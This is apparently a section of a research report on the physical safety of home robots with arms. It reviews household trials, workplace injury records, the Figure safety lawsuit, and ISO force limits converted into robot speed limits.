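Customers also change their homes before the robot arrives. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), the reporter Christine Ji describes putting away her post and taping paper over photographs of herself, because Tau's operators would see everything. She kept the robots out of her bedroom and bathroom, a choice Tau offers by default. Tau keeps unblurred footage indefinitely for training unless a customer asks for deletion. These privacy precautions also affect the safety record, because the robots work in tidier rooms than they would on an ordinary day and may spend little time in bathrooms, where floors are wet and space is tight.

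Gatsby (2026), another San Francisco start-up, announced that it had cleaned a customer's apartment with a humanoid robot on 14 May 2026. It had picked the customer at random from its waiting list. A visit costs $150. KG95's *Who's Ready for a Robot Housekeeper?* (2026) reports that a visit lasts about three hours and covers dishes, floors, surfaces, bed-making and laundry.

Reports differ on how autonomous Gatsby is. PYMNTS describes the service as running with no live operator, whereas KG95 mentions people who can log in remotely to help. Both could be true if staff connect only when the robot gets stuck. In that case, the number of connections per visit would be a much better measure of autonomy than the label "autonomous". Gatsby's announcement is a press release about a first success, and a customer's account of a visit that went badly would be more useful.

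The company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for home use. In a 2025 test for the Wall Street Journal, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For complicated chores such as vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset would control the robot and see through its cameras. In a video described by the Jerusalem Post, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee found that 1X had shown only two fully autonomous tasks, opening the door to guests and taking away a plastic cup. A person had to control the robot at least partly for the others, and customers would book that help in advance through an app.

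Those accounts are a year old, and NEO has probably improved since. In August 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported that 1X and Weave, the laundry company, expected to start delivering home robots to customers later in the year. The 2025 demonstrations are therefore little evidence of how NEO behaves after a month in a family's living room.

### Assistive arms, a care robot and an office fleet

Academic researchers have usually worked with fewer robots, but they describe failures in more detail. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System for Out-of-lab Use* (Nanavati et al., 2025) describes tests of a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. Six people with motor impairments, including a member of the research team, used it to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The team member then ate ten meals with it at home over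 five days.

In the first study, the arm picked up about 80% of the bites it tried to take from main dishes. At that rate, it misses about eight times while picking up 30 bites for a meal. The user can usually ask it to try again. At home, the arm had more trouble, for instance when the user ate in bed or watched television in dim light. He still finished all ten meals, because he could adjust the arm's settings and take over some of its decisions.

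The robot would have failed without an attentive user's help. Relying on the user in this way would be much harder if that person had dementia, or if the robot worked while everyone was out. Feeding also requires the contact that robots are usually designed to avoid, because the fork has to reach the mouth of someone who may be unable to push the arm away.

*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha et al., 2024) gave the user more control. For seven days, a man with quadriplegia drove a mobile manipulator around his own home by moving his head. Errors in such a trial can come from the interface and the driver as well as the robot, so the results don't carry over directly to a robot controlled by a learned policy.

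The Hobbit project, in the mid-2010s, is still one of the longest trials of a robot with an arm in private homes. *Hobbit* (Bajones et al., 2018) reports 371 days of autonomous operation with 18 people aged 75 or over in Austria, Greece and Sweden, about three weeks per household. The wheeled robot was designed to detect falls and help prevent them, for instance by picking objects up from the floor. Residents repeatedly misinterpreted what it was doing. The researchers concluded that such misunderstandings become apparent only in people's own homes, where nobody follows a script.

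Google ran a much larger trial in its own offices. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 mobile manipulators that learned to sort waste in three office buildings over 24 months. The robots moved rubbish that staff had put in the wrong bins to the right ones. They learned from this work and from practising on rubbish in a separate area. The training data came to 9,527 hours.

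In controlled tests, the best system sorted about 84% of items correctly. In real use, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 40 to 50%. These figures measure different things, but a good test score may still translate into a smaller practical benefit. The robots' main failures were missed grasps and sorting errors, which did little harm because the waste would have been in the wrong bin anyway. Two years among office workers could also have produced valuable data on near misses and blocked corridors, but the published results are about waste.

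Care homes combine features of a workplace and a private home. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots and sensors in both care homes and private homes. Care homes usually have staff on site who, if trained, can reset or reposition a robot. In a private home, hours or days may pass between carers' visits, and the household has to rely on remote support or fix the problem itself. Care homes also have more regular layouts, with similar rooms and shared corridors, so a robot that has learned one room has partly learned the next.

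### Why the robots failed

The failures had several causes, and each could injure someone under less fortunate circumstances.

| Cause | Reported problem | How it could lead to an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The feeding arm had trouble in dim light | A fork approaches a face that the camera barely detects |
| Grasping | The feeding arm missed about one bite in five | The robot drops a knife or a hot pan |
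| Navigation | Tau's robot struggled on stairs | The robot falls on someone below it |
| Hardware | An operator's equipment overheated and the robot stalled | The robot stalls while leaning over a person |
| Network | Care robots may lose their connection | A remote operator can't stop the arm |
| Misunderstanding | Residents misread Hobbit's actions | Someone steps into the robot's path |

Published accounts count failures in different ways or not at all, so they can't be used to rank these causes by frequency. Journalists are also more likely to notice a robot stuck on the front steps than one that misjudges a distance by two centimetres and corrects itself.

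**Perception.** Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues observe that lighting in a private home changes through the day and that robots often see people and objects only in part. They recommend combining several types of sensor, such as cameras, radar and microphones. Sunday, by contrast, is moving towards using only cameras. 周 reports that Memo carried a temporary lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, during its trial to collect data for a future camera-only system. If Memo also used the lidar to navigate, the trial would be weaker evidence for that system.

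**Grasping.** The risk from dropped objects usually depends more on what the robot is holding than on how often it drops things. A robot that drops one item in a hundred is a nuisance if it handles laundry but dangerous if it carries full kettles. Developers can use tests on clothes to improve a gripper, but not to learn what happens when it drops something heavy, hot or sharp.

**Navigation.** Rivière and Denain found that robots already deliver food in several cities and move goods through warehouses with high reliability. Indoor spaces with frail people are still difficult to navigate. Walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands crowd the corridors and rooms of care homes, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn of trips and collisions. Private homes have fewer of these aids, but residents keep them in unpredictable places.

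A robot can also create a hazard by standing still. In a care home, someone may trip over a large robot's charging cable, and evacuation rules limit where the robot may wait, turn or charge. A robot can park across a fire exit even when its navigation program works as designed, and an evaluator who records only collisions would miss this hazard.

**Hardware.** Before the trial, Sunday tested every assembled Memo for 50 hours with vibration, impacts and repeated movements, and put individual parts through hundreds of thousands of cycles or more. That probably helped the robots avoid breakdowns during their few weeks in homes. But if each mission lasted an hour, the robots folded for only about 121 hours in total. A single robot working two hours a day would exceed that in about two months, so the trial provides little evidence about worn joints, frayed cables or ageing batteries.

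Tau's stalls came from equipment outside the robot. A remotely driven robot depends on the operator's headset or controls, the computers at both ends and everything that connects them. A laboratory test of the robot alone would miss a fault in any of this equipment.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise that a robot should keep its basic local functions when its network connection fails and make clear which services are unavailable. This matters most for robots that depend on remote help to recover from problems. Someone who has set up a robot for an elderly parent may assume that an operator is always watching, even when a broken router has cut the operator off.

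In the early weeks of Sunday's trial, household members could give Memo instructions but did not know what it would do next. In response, the company added a live view of the robot's current task and progress to its app. This helps whoever is holding the phone, but not a visitor, or a toddler who sees the arm stop and assumes that it has finished. The Hobbit researchers ran into the same problem a decade earlier, so improvements in learned policies since then do not seem to have removed it.

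Speech makes a robot easier to start but can also cause errors. Memo's users started 77% of missions by voice at first and 91% within a week. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that homes can be noisy, which makes speech recognition less reliable, and that many older people have impaired hearing or declining memory. They favour short prompts and clear confirmations over long dialogues. A mistaken command does little harm if it makes a robot fold towels too early, but if the robot can carry soup, it would be wise to confirm the instruction first.

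Too many warnings can also cause trouble, because staff may switch off a system that works well technically if its alerts add to their workload. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore recommend recording false alarms per day, time to recover from faults and the effect on staff workload, in addition to accuracy. Sunday's average of under three minutes is close to a measure of recovery time, but a household can't work out how much disruption to expect without also knowing the number of interventions.

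### How many missions without an injury are enough?

Sunday has reported no injury count for its trial. To illustrate the most that 121 missions could show, suppose a similar trial counted injuries and found none.

Let $p$ be the chance of an injury in one mission. If missions are independent, the chance of completing $n$ of them without an injury is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on $p$, set this chance to 5% and solve:

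$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and with $n = 121$ it gives a bound of about 2.5%, or one injury in 40 missions. A robot that injured someone once in every 100 missions on average would still have about a 30% chance of completing 121 missions without an injury ($0.99^{121} \approx 0.30$).

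Missions in the same home tend to have similar outcomes, so the upper bound needs the same correction as the one for Figure's 420 attempts. Sunday averaged about six missions per home across 20 homes. If the correlation between missions in the same home is $\rho = 0.3$, the 121 missions are equivalent to 48 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 6%.

Showing that a robot causes fewer than one injury per 10,000 missions takes about 30,000 independent missions without an injury, since $3/30{,}000 = 1/10{,}000$. Assuming Sunday's trial lasted four weeks, its robots completed about 30 missions a week, and at that pace 30,000 missions would take 19 years. Robots in a thousand homes could complete them in about 20 weeks. A single injury would raise the number of missions needed to about 47,000.

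Whether one injury per 10,000 missions is acceptable depends on how serious the injuries are. A household that runs three missions a week would expect one injury about every 64 years, but 100,000 such households would have about 1,560 a year. That might be tolerable if all the injuries were pinched fingers, but not if some were burns to children.

Software updates complicate the count further. 周 reports that Sunday updated its robots about once a week during the trial. An update may make a robot safer, but it can also introduce a new fault, so missions completed with the old version are only partial evidence for the new one. If a company updated a thousand robots every week and restarted the count each time, it would collect only about 1,500 missions per version at Sunday's assumed pace, enough to put the upper limit at one injury in 500 missions. In practice, engineers would carry over some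 of the earlier evidence, but they would need reason to believe that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour.

Companies could learn faster by counting events that are more common than injuries, such as unplanned contact with a person. Suppose one unplanned contact in 100 causes an injury. About 300 missions without unplanned contact would be enough to show that a robot makes fewer than one such contact per 100 missions, which would imply fewer than one injury per 10,000 missions. But the assumed ratio needs its own evidence, and it changes with the chore. An arm holding a kettle is much more likely to injure someone on contact than an arm holding a sock.

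## What do injury and incident records show?

Most records of robot injuries come from factories, where workers have lost fingers and, in a few dozen US cases, died. Many of those who died had approached a robot to clear a jam or fix a fault. There is far less information about homes. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from the handful of known cases without knowing how many home robots with arms are in use and for how many hours.

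### Deaths at work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and read each match to check that a robot was involved. The search found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years.

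In 32 of these deaths, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. In 34, the robot was fixed in place. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Ten descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain. The true numbers may be higher because many descriptions are short.

A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it. Layne also recounts the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979. An arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept operating, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

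Even the number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more than Layne's 41, over a period two years shorter. The most likely explanation is that the earlier count used a broader definition of "robot", a term that Layne notes has no clear definition. Layne also considers 41 an undercount, partly because the search behind it left out words such as "manipulator".

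Deaths stayed fairly level, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. Deaths per robot have probably fallen, though worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots in American factories.

### Injuries at work

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or loss of an eye within 24 hours. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities such as hands, which a sensor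 that reliably detects a standing adult may miss.

The reports cover only employers under federal OSHA. California runs its own program, so the reports would not normally include an accident in which a prototype broke an employee's leg at a San Francisco robot company.

Insurance claims also capture minor injuries. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026), Suresh, Konda and colleagues searched the state insurer's database by keyword, had three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases, and kept 1,076 as robot-related. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%.

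Half of the claims cost $532 or less, but six claims for permanent total disability made up 49% of the $8.3 million total. A simple count of injuries would not show this difference in severity.

| | US deaths, 1992–2017 | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Fixed robots | 34 | 54 | 937 |
| Mobile robots | 7 | 23 | 64 |
| Mobile share where the type is known | 17% | 30% | 6% |

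Mobile robots account for the largest share of the severe injury reports. This may be because these records are the most recent and mobile robots have become more common, or because mobile robots tend to cause worse injuries, such as a crushed foot instead of a bruised arm. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Suresh and colleagues labelled 76% of the Ohio cases "collaborative" based on the type of work, such as assembly, material handling or welding, not the model of robot. The figure therefore doesn't show that arms designed to work beside people caused most of the injuries. The data also begin in 2001, years before such arms were common. They suggest that future injury reports include the robot's model number.

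Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all the employers. Fewer factory jobs, or more large companies insuring themselves, could also have reduced the number of claims.

A Korean study offers a rough comparison between factories and other workplaces. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, of which 355 happened in manufacturing and 14 in services and construction. Manufacturing used 89% of the country's industrial robots and had 96% of the accidents. Per robot, the remaining businesses had about a third as many accidents:

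$$\frac{14/11}{355/89} \approx 0.32$$

This may mean that robots outside factories are smaller or do easier jobs, or that restaurants and shops report fewer accidents than car plants do. Because the study counts injured operators, it would also leave out a customer knocked over by a robot.

### How much of the factory pattern carries over to a home?

In a traditional factory, a fence keeps people away while the arm is running, so they come within reach mainly when something needs fixing. The large share of deaths during maintenance therefore doesn't show that robots are safe during normal work. In a home, people are within reach at all hours. Maintenance would probably account for a smaller share of injuries there, because ordinary chores would create many more chances for contact.

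Clearing a jam would still be dangerous, and residents would have to do it themselves. If a sock got caught in a wheel or a mug handle stuck in the gripper, whoever was nearest might just pull it out. A trained factory worker would first disconnect the power and lock the switch so nobody could turn it back on. A household is unlikely to have such a routine, and unplugging a battery-powered robot from its charger does not stop the robot.

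A robot that retries after an error, as Figure's did in its video, may make this worse, because an arm that looks stuck may start moving again just as someone reaches in to help.

Home robots are usually lighter and weaker than the arms in a car plant, so the same mistake should be less likely to kill someone. Being lighter and weaker helps less with injuries that don't depend on motor strength. In at least 202 of the Ohio claims, the robot was unpowered. Workers can walk into a parked arm or strain their backs lifting a robot part, and a resident could strain their back lifting a fallen humanoid.

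Inexperience may also contribute to injuries. Of the 158 claims in Ohio's service sector, 98 came from temporary workers placed in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often don't know the site well and may have had too little safety training. A babysitter or an overnight guest would know even less about a family's robot.

Workplace records would miss most injuries from household robots because residents are not at work. A nurse whose employer sends her to a patient's home could file a workers' compensation claim if the patient's robot hurt her, but the patient or a self-employed cleaner without coverage could not.

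### Robot vacuum cleaners and mowers

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are the closest mass-market precedent. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries from products like these using emergency department records from a sample of about 100 hospitals, out of roughly 5,000 that have emergency departments. This works well for bicycles and ladders, which injure many people. But if a new home robot sent 50 people a year to hospital across the country, the sample would contain about one of them, and that case could be identified only if hospital staff recorded that a robot was involved.

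The European Union's Safety Gate publishes alerts from national authorities about products they consider dangerous. An alert can reveal a serious defect, such as a battery that overheats, before many people are hurt. The number of alerts is a poor measure of injuries, because one alert may cover a few hundred units or a few million, and authorities can only report products they have examined or heard about.

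Even excellent injury data on robot vacuums and mowers would cover only some of the risks of a mobile manipulator. A robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms, stays on the floor and carries nothing. It can trip someone, catch hair in its brush or have a battery fire. A mower's blades are much more dangerous, but they sit under a cover at ground level, and a family can usually stay off the lawn while the mower runs. A mobile manipulator can reach a person's face, drop a pan from counter height or hand a child something harmful.

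Tripping is probably the hazard that carries over most directly to homes and offices, and falls can be serious. In the Ohio data, falls, slips and trips cost an average of $21,498 per claim, almost three times the overall average, though not all of these workers fell over a robot. Many of the people home robots are meant to help are old and break bones more easily than factory workers.

### A kicked child and other humanoid cases

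In early June 2026, news outlets reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* for the Asia Business Daily, identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. It was performing a martial arts routine before a crowd when the kindergarten-age boy leaned in close. A spinning kick hit him in the abdomen, and he crouched in pain. He was reportedly not seriously injured.

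Accounts differ on who or what was controlling the robot. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the parents allege staff were operating the robot and offered no help afterwards. Both accounts could be true if an operator started a stored routine.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". This is plausible, and it makes the case more useful for home safety, because a robot can carry out a kick perfectly and still injure a child who steps into its path. A company that recorded only malfunctions could have logged nothing that day. The show needed a barrier, or a reliable way to detect the boy and stop the robot in time.

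Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons without giving a source. The figure is a weak basis for judging the danger, because the harm from a kick depends on the foot's speed, its hardness and where it lands, as well as on the peak force.

The case is also weak evidence about how learned policies behave in unfamiliar homes. A home robot has no reason to do spinning kicks, and nothing suggests that the G1 misjudged an unfamiliar scene. But children do walk up to moving robots. Lim reports that a G1 had injured another child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province.

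Cases like these become public largely because someone films them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an online monitor of AI incidents that draws on press stories. One entry, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), covers a kick that caused an engineer pain. The public AI Incident Database also relies heavily on news reports. Such collections will probably include a humanoid filmed kicking someone but may miss a home robot that bruises its owner's wrist.

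The monitor also lists allegations alongside actual injuries. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, concerns claims that a court has yet to test. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore be an unreliable estimate of how often robots hurt people.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

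Robert Gruendel, who had led product safety at Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

Gruendel alleges that in impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. According to Futurism, the complaint describes the robot as moving at "super-human speed" in these tests. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, reports a further allegation that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

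Gruendel also makes allegations about Figure's plans to put robots in homes. He says the robots could not reliably detect people nearby and had not completed the safety certification required for fully autonomous operation. When Adcock, the chief executive, asked what home use would require, Gruendel wrote a detailed plan, which he says the leadership sidelined. He alleges that the company showed investors a rigorous safety plan and cut it back after the funding round closed. He also says the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

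A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a pay rise and a good review only weeks before his dismissal. Public reports show no ruling on the allegations so far.

Gruendel's claims are one side of an employment dispute, but many of them can be checked against impact-test measurements and any records the company has of a certified emergency stop. Even if the claims are true of Figure 02, they may not apply to its successor, Figure 03, which did chores in 30 homes in 2026 and may have lower forces and better sensing.

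The alleged refrigerator incident also shows a gap in the records. Nobody lost a finger or went to hospital, so it would not count as a severe injury, and nobody would have filed a compensation claim. The public knows about it only because Gruendel sued. He also says Figure had no system for reporting incidents when he joined in 2024. If so, the company itself may have no record of earlier near misses.

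Figure had announced plans that could have filled part of this gap. Before his dismissal, Gruendel presented the company's new centre for humanoid safety, which would test how well robots recognise people and animals and avoid injuring them. The centre would also publish quarterly reports, according to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. These reports would be most useful if they included near misses and the hours the robots had worked.

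### How the same count gives different rates

The number of injuries in a record depends on more than how dangerous the robots are. If robots cause $\lambda$ injuries per hour of use, run for $H$ hours in total, and a share $q$ of the injuries gets recorded, the expected count is

$$C = \lambda H q$$

A low count of reported injuries can mean that the injury rate is low, but it can also mean that few robots are in use or that people rarely report injuries. For home robots with arms, both the amount of use and the share of injuries reported are unknown.

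The 41 deaths Layne reports come to about 1.6 a year. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary, cites a 2021 industry estimate of over 310,000 industrial robots in US factories. There were fewer in the 1990s, so the average over the whole period may have been closer to 150,000. Nobody recorded how long people spent within reach of the robots, so the 60 and 600 hours below are guesses.

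| Assumed exposure | Rate from the same 41 deaths |
|---|---|
| 310,000 robots | 5 deaths per million robots a year |
| 150,000 robots | 11 deaths per million robots a year |
| 310,000 robots, each with a person in reach for 60 hours a year | 8.5 deaths per 100 million hours in reach |
| 310,000 robots, each with a person in reach for 600 hours a year | 0.85 deaths per 100 million hours in reach |

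Suppose a home robot has someone within reach for two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, and is as dangerous per hour as a factory robot. A million home robots would then kill about 62 people a year under the 60-hour guess, or about six under the 600-hour guess. Neither figure is a forecast, because real home robots are weaker and should be less deadly per hour. But whether "five deaths per million robots" is reassuring depends on how much time people spent near them.

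A count of zero injuries has the same problem. Even if none of Tau's first 200 or so cleanings injured anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in every 67 visits, by the rule of three.

Better classification would help with $q$. In Washington State, investigators look for robot injuries by searching for keywords in the state's injury data and in field inspectors' reports. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* argues that a standard way to classify these injuries would make cases easier to find. When Layne's study appeared in 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. These changes would mainly improve workplace data and would not measure hours of use in homes.

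Manufacturers are in the best position to supply their robots' operating hours. Sunday, for example, reported the share of task time its robots spent under remote control, so it presumably knows the total. If companies published total hours, the number of homes and every injury or unplanned contact, outsiders could calculate rates and compare robots.

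## How hard may a robot touch a person?

ISO's guidance for industrial robots allows a blow of up to 280 newtons to an adult's chest or hand, provided it lasts less than half a second. If the robot traps the hand against something, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg load. These limits are part of an approach called power and force limiting, which caps how hard a robot can press or strike instead of keeping people away. A home robot needs a similar approach because people have to share rooms such as the kitchen with it. But the limits are based on healthy adult volunteers, and they do not cover a robot holding a knife or a hot pan.

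### Force, pressure and time

ISO published the limits in 2016 in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. They depend on the part of the body and on whether it can move away. In a brief impact, or transient contact, the arm strikes and the body part recoils. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot holds the body part against something and keeps pressing. People tolerate short loads better than long ones, so for most body parts the limit for an impact is twice the limit for clamping. The German accident insurers' guide, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), lists the same values:

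| Body region | Force, clamping | Force, brief impact | Pressure, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no value | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | no value | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it presses the rim of a plate against the back of someone's hand, and the rim touches 0.2 cm² of skin, a force of only 40 newtons produces a pressure of 200 newtons per square centimetre, about the limit for that spot. If the robot pushes with a padded forearm, the force limit matters more, because the pressure on the skin stays low but a strong push could still hurt deeper tissue or knock the person over.

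π0.7 can move for half a second before it switches to a newer plan, so something faster has to detect the contact and reduce the force. Simulated benchmarks can also be too lenient. SafeVLA-Bench flagged a robot for pressing with more than 200 newtons, which is already 60 newtons above the limit for a trapped hand.

### Do the limits mark pain or injury?

The pressure limits are based on the point at which pressure becomes painful. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until it began to hurt. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure.

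The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries milder than grade 1, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling of these limits for brief impacts also comes from earlier literature, which mostly supports a factor above two.

Later tests suggest that a permitted blow to the chest would hurt most adults. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe swinging a foam-faced pendulum at healthy volunteers of working age. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before the impact, and the researchers raised the speed in small steps until each volunteer felt slight pain. Three-quarters felt it by about 110 newtons on the breastbone and 120 on the chest muscle, where ISO permits 280. The corresponding values for the hand were 250 to 480 newtons, so the limit there looks about right or even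 cautious. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might make someone faint and fall.

Individuals also differ a great deal. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 40 men at 29 points on the body. Depending on the point, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 newtons, and the average maximum the men could bear ranged from 90 to 430 newtons.

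A robot may be able to injure a person without causing pain. In a small pilot study reported in *From Head to Toe*, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) struck volunteers' arms and hands until a bruise or swelling appeared, and found that the thresholds for pain were higher than those for injury. Visual examination missed some injuries, and MRI scans were more reliable. The results were preliminary and the injuries minor, but the findings weaken engineers' usual assumption that pain comes before injury and that a robot below the pain limit therefore can't injure anyone.

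Behrens and Pliske recommended that future standards adopt their pressure limits, which are mostly lower than the 2016 limits. But the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 contains the 2016 limits unchanged in an annex, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. ISO wrote that edition for industrial workplaces, so it does not establish what pressure is acceptable in a home.

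### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of an impact depends on how fast the robot is moving, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. The model in ISO/TS 15066, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step, treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$ and moves at speed $v$. The body part has an effective mass $m_H$ and is at rest. The spring, with stiffness $k$, represents the soft tissue.

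The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed $v_*$. Momentum is conserved, so

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy lost up to that moment has gone into the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}$$

A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/(2k)$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

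$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \tfrac12 \mu v_{\max}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Whether the arm then bounces off makes no difference, because the force has already peaked.

The effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. For the robot, ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 28 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load has an effective mass of 15 kg. For an adult's chest, the specification uses 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. That makes $\mu$ about 10.9 kg, and

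$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{10.9 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.54 \text{ m/s}$$

The hand is stiffer, at 75 newtons per millimetre, but its effective mass is only 0.6 kg, so the blow pushes it away. The same robot may strike it at about 1.35 m/s.

Small changes in the situation alter these speeds considerably. If the hand is against a wall and can't recoil, $m_H$ is in effect infinite and $\mu$ rises to the robot's full 15 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed then falls from 1.35 to 0.13 m/s. If engineers set the chest limit at 110 newtons, the force at which most of Behrens and Pliske's volunteers felt pain on the breastbone, the permitted speed for a chest impact would fall from 0.54 to 0.21 m/s. If the robot drives into someone's chest with its whole body, giving it an effective mass of 100 kg, the permitted speed is 0.33 m/s even with ISO's limit.

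The model also assumes that the arm coasts into the person, whereas under a controller like the one in π0.5 the motors keep pushing it towards its target. The robot's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues show that the simple estimate of this mass can be too low in some postures, which would make the calculated speed too high. Newer controllers enforce contact limits directly, but *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that their guarantees hold only if the models of contact and injury are right.

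### A toddler's head at gripper height

ISO/TS 15066 has no impact limit for the head or face, which Behrens and Elkmann interpret as a ban on such impacts. DGUV tells engineers to arrange the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head, even under foreseeable misuse. Where they can't rule out contact, they must minimize it and measure the forces. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

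In a factory, engineers can often keep a robot's arm below the heads of standing adults. A two-year-old is a little under 90 cm tall, about the height of a kitchen counter. In a home, a gripper sliding a cup across a low table or lowering a plate from the counter may pass in front of the child's face. Adults also sit on sofas, lie in bed and crouch to pick things up. A home robot could do very little if it avoided every height where a head might be, so it would have to detect heads reliably and stop in time.

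The two-mass model is misleading for children if engineers change only the body mass. Suppose a 15 kg child's chest has an effective mass of 8 kg, instead of the adult value of 40 kg. With the adult force limit and stiffness, the permitted robot speed near the child rises from 0.54 to about 0.78 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. A sensible calculation also needs a lower force limit, but researchers can't ethically run pain tests on children to find it.

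In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into a 15 kg crash-test dummy representing a child of three to five. At 3.1 m/s, roughly the speed of a jog, the risk of serious injury was 14% for the head and 20% for the neck. For the chest, it was 32% with a 60 kg robot and 51% when the robot carried a passenger, for a total of 133 kg. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, the blow itself caused no significant risk of serious head or chest injury.

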